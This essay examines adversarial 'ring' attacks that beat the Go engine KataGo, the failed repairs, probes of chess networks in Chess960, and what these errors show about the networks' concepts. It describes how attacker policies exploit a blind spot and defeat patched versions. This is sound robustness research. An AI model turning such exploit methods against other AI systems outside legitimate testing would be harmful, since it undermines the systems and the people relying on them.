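KataGo can usually save the ring by capturing the weak stones inside it. In one game the team analysed, the attacker began the inner group at move 20 and started surrounding the ring at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. The team's Go expert thought that a player with only a few months' experience might have found a saving move. KataGo typically rates its winning chances above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that the estimate can stay high for many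 moves after the loss has become irreversible.

The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search (with the rule against early passing switched on). The attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough, the researchers estimate, for KataGo to play well above the level of the best humans. With 10 million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

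Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. It lost to a novice on the research team, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade, after more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS.

Other engines have this weakness too. Without further training, the same attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two engines that almost never lose to people. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo that the team had no part in. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

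The attacker's strategy was new, and it beat an engine that no human could match in ordinary play. But Pelrine could explain it in familiar terms such as surrounding and capturing. As with Lee Sedol's move 78, much of its value came from a weakness in the opponent. A strategy can therefore be new and reliably beat a superhuman engine without containing a new idea about how to play Go well.

### What changes when the ring is broken

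Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo loses these games because of the ring itself or just because the positions are complicated, by comparing pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, they changed the colour of a single stone so that the ring was no longer closed. The change didn't affect which groups were alive, how many liberties they had or what the best move was, and it altered the score by at most one point. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

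The researchers also compared the network's activations for the closed ring and the broken one. In layer 26, two or three sets of activations differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed the same activations. The difference was fainter in a position where the ring was alive, and it disappeared when the altered stone had no effect on whether there was a ring. The researchers compared only a few positions and didn't alter the activations to see whether KataGo's judgment changed. They caution that the problem may start in an earlier layer.

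David Wu, who wrote KataGo, has suggested an explanation. Information about a group passes from stone to stone through the network's layers. If the stones form a ring, the information may go around it more than once, causing the network to count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe.

Suppose a line of stones has eight liberties, and they are counted by moving from stone to stone and keeping a running total. The count stops at eight when it reaches the end of the line. If the same stones form a ring, the count can keep going around, and after three laps the total is 24. A player doesn't need to rush to defend a group with 24 liberties, but a group with eight may be about to be captured.

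Nobody has confirmed that KataGo's network does this. The explanation also has to account for KataGo's input, which already includes some liberty counts computed by a separate program. But this explanation would show why closing the ring matters so much even though doing so doesn't change the group's safety.

### Attempts at repair

If KataGo failed only because it had never seen such rings, a few examples might be enough to teach it. In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions he chose by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo limited to 32 passes of search. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the newer networks, and it began to win again.

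*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this repair and two others, and new attackers beat all three. The second repair was to train KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, so that each learned to beat the latest version of the other. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, whose layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer.

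| Network | Search passes per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, June 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
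| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table exploit rings, but they differ, so the rise between 2023 and 2024 doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. The repairs made attacks require more resources, but the nine rounds also seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, because the unrepaired network won 66 per cent of its games against the repaired one.

The new rings differ from the old ones mainly in their size, their place on the board and the shape of the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences are subtle to humans and hardly affect how difficult the attack is to stop. A player who has understood one ring can deal with the others, but the repaired networks learned to handle only the rings they had trained on. Since a concept has to apply to new cases, the networks hadn't acquired the concept that people form from these rings.

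The transformer's failure counts against the idea that the convolutional design causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an engine that plays only itself may never have to learn about rings. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players and tested them on 24 games from the original attack. By their measure, the attack's chance of success was 70 per cent against the convolutional network and 24 per cent against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. This suggests that self-play isn't the whole explanation, since networks trained without it can have the same weakness. Rings are uncommon in human games too, so their rarity in both kinds of training may be the common cause.

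The mixed design looks promising, but Ju and colleagues tested it on recorded games, not against an attacker trained to beat it. The earlier repairs also did well until someone trained a new attacker. The figures for KataGo end in May 2024, and its training has continued since, so its current networks may be harder or easier to beat.

### Chess from shuffled starting positions

Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces, tests a chess network on unfamiliar positions without an opponent looking for its weaknesses. Knights still benefit from outposts and rooks from open files. Lomasov and colleagues probed a network that plays without search. They put its rating at 2,750 in ordinary chess but say that its play drops "closer to amateur level" in Chess960. Top grandmasters also lose their opening knowledge in Chess960, but nobody thinks their play drops to amateur level.

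The researchers' probes for six concepts, trained on ordinary chess, also did worse on Chess960. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best of their three kinds of probe.

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 |
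| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 |

Across all three kinds of probe, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 12 percentage points, averaging about 8. That is less than the "10-20%" in the paper's abstract. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts.

The probes may partly explain the lower accuracy on Chess960. If they detected outposts partly from something that usually accompanies them, such as a castled king, they would do worse on Chess960 even if the network represented outposts as well there as in standard chess. Probes trained on Chess960 alone did no better overall, but they had very few positions to learn from.

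The fall in playing strength is harder to attribute to the probes, and it seems much larger than the fall in their accuracy. If both results are right, much of the network's skill in ordinary chess depends on something other than these six concepts, or on using them in ways that suit only familiar arrangements of pieces. We can't tell which from the probes' scores.

### Added stones and fortresses

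Wang and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment in which Lan and colleagues looked for small changes to a position that mislead engines like AlphaZero. When they added two carefully chosen moves to a Go position, KataGo played badly if it made fewer than 50 passes of search. The added moves hardly changed KataGo's evaluation of the position when it made 800 passes.

This suggests that the network's initial evaluation depends on irrelevant details. But Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's input includes the recent moves, so the network received a game in which it seemed to have just played a poor move. The result is therefore weaker evidence about KataGo's concepts than the ring attack, which uses only legal moves in complete games and works even when KataGo searches much more deeply.

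In chess, the best-known examples are fortresses, where the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the stronger side can't make progress. The endgame with two blocked extra pawns, used earlier to illustrate representational content, is one. Engines have a reputation for rating such positions as winning for the stronger side. More search may not help much, because the stronger side still has its extra material at the end of every line, even though it never manages to use it. A human player can notice that the stronger side has no plan that could work.

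As in that endgame, an engine that gives a fortress a high value may be wrong about the result of perfect play but right about how such games usually end. A single fortress doesn't show how often current engines make this mistake, and an endgame tablebase corrects it once few enough pieces remain. Fortresses are therefore weaker evidence here than the attacks on KataGo.

### From the error to the content

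To estimate who is winning, KataGo's value network has to take account of how safe each group is. In ordinary games, its judgment of safety closely matches whether groups are alive. But it misjudges doomed groups that form a ring, and its errors follow a pattern. Its judgment changes when a stone opens the ring, even if the stone doesn't affect the group's fate, and training on some rings doesn't correct its judgment of others. One can argue from these errors that the network tracks a property that nearly always coincides with being alive, and doesn't represent being alive at all. That property might be a high total of liberties, where each lap of a ring counts the same liberties again.

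A natural reply is that people who have a concept also misapply it. Go players often misjudge whether groups are alive, and nobody says that they lack the concept. Such errors can even be systematic. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to a viewer who has measured them. The viewer has the concept of length, and the error comes from the visual system.

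However, the viewer can measure the lines and trust the result. KataGo's closest equivalent to measuring is search. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 passes of search. With 500,000 passes, it preferred a winning move in eight of them. This supports the reply, because the engine as a whole can sometimes correct its network's initial evaluation.

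But the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions where it stops, so it may correct the mistake only when it reaches the capture. The attacker's games fit this explanation. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with little search, the fastest capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 wins against KataGo with 10 million passes, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion passes in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move every time.

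Another reply is that the network has the right content but too little computation to apply it everywhere. A ladder can run across the whole board, and Go networks have often misjudged ladders, so Wu wrote a separate program that calculates them for KataGo. These mistakes seem to come from too little calculation, not from a different idea of capture. The researchers also built a position that Black can win by a simple rule: whenever White plays between two black groups, connect them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 per cent of the time, probably because Black has to follow the rule without error for many moves.

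Some of the later attacks may work the same way. In one, KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the repair study, suggested that this attack delays the collapse just long enough that the network doesn't detect a problem.

Limited computation explains the failures on rings less fully. Opening the ring makes a difference even when the groups, the liberties and the best move stay the same, which it shouldn't if the difficulty of the position were the whole problem. The transformer can compare distant points directly, so it should also have helped more, but it misjudged rings even on an 11 by 11 board.

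But a computation that goes wrong in a regular way still computes something, and we can describe the result either as a mistaken judgment about whether a group is alive or as a correct count of something else. The right description depends on what determines the content of KataGo's internal states. If a state's function is to help predict the result of the game, as a teleosemantic theory might hold, KataGo misrepresents the ring as safe. If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, KataGo may be correctly representing a property that Go players have no use for.

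Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by separately varying a ring's size, its true number of liberties and the number of moves needed to capture it. If Wu is right, the network should still misjudge small rings that are close to capture, and altering the activations that carry the supposed liberty count should correct its judgment. If the network mainly lacks enough computation, it should make more errors as the capture gets further away, whether or not the stones form a ring.

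If the network does track a different property, its content would match no concept Go players use, so on Been Kim's diagram it would belong to machines but not to humans. But it would be narrower than the human concept, because it would work only for the shapes that are common in training, while a person who understands capture can apply the idea to a group of any shape. It also wouldn't be novel in the sense used here, because players can describe it in words they already have, as a count that includes the same liberties more than once.

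Some of the features that nobody has been able to explain in chess and Go networks may group positions in ways that would improve human play. Others may be shortcuts that win games only because the exceptions rarely occur. A list of the positions that activate a feature most strongly could look equally puzzling in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to build positions where the supposed concept appears without the patterns that usually accompany it, or the patterns appear without the concept, and check whether following the feature still leads to good moves.
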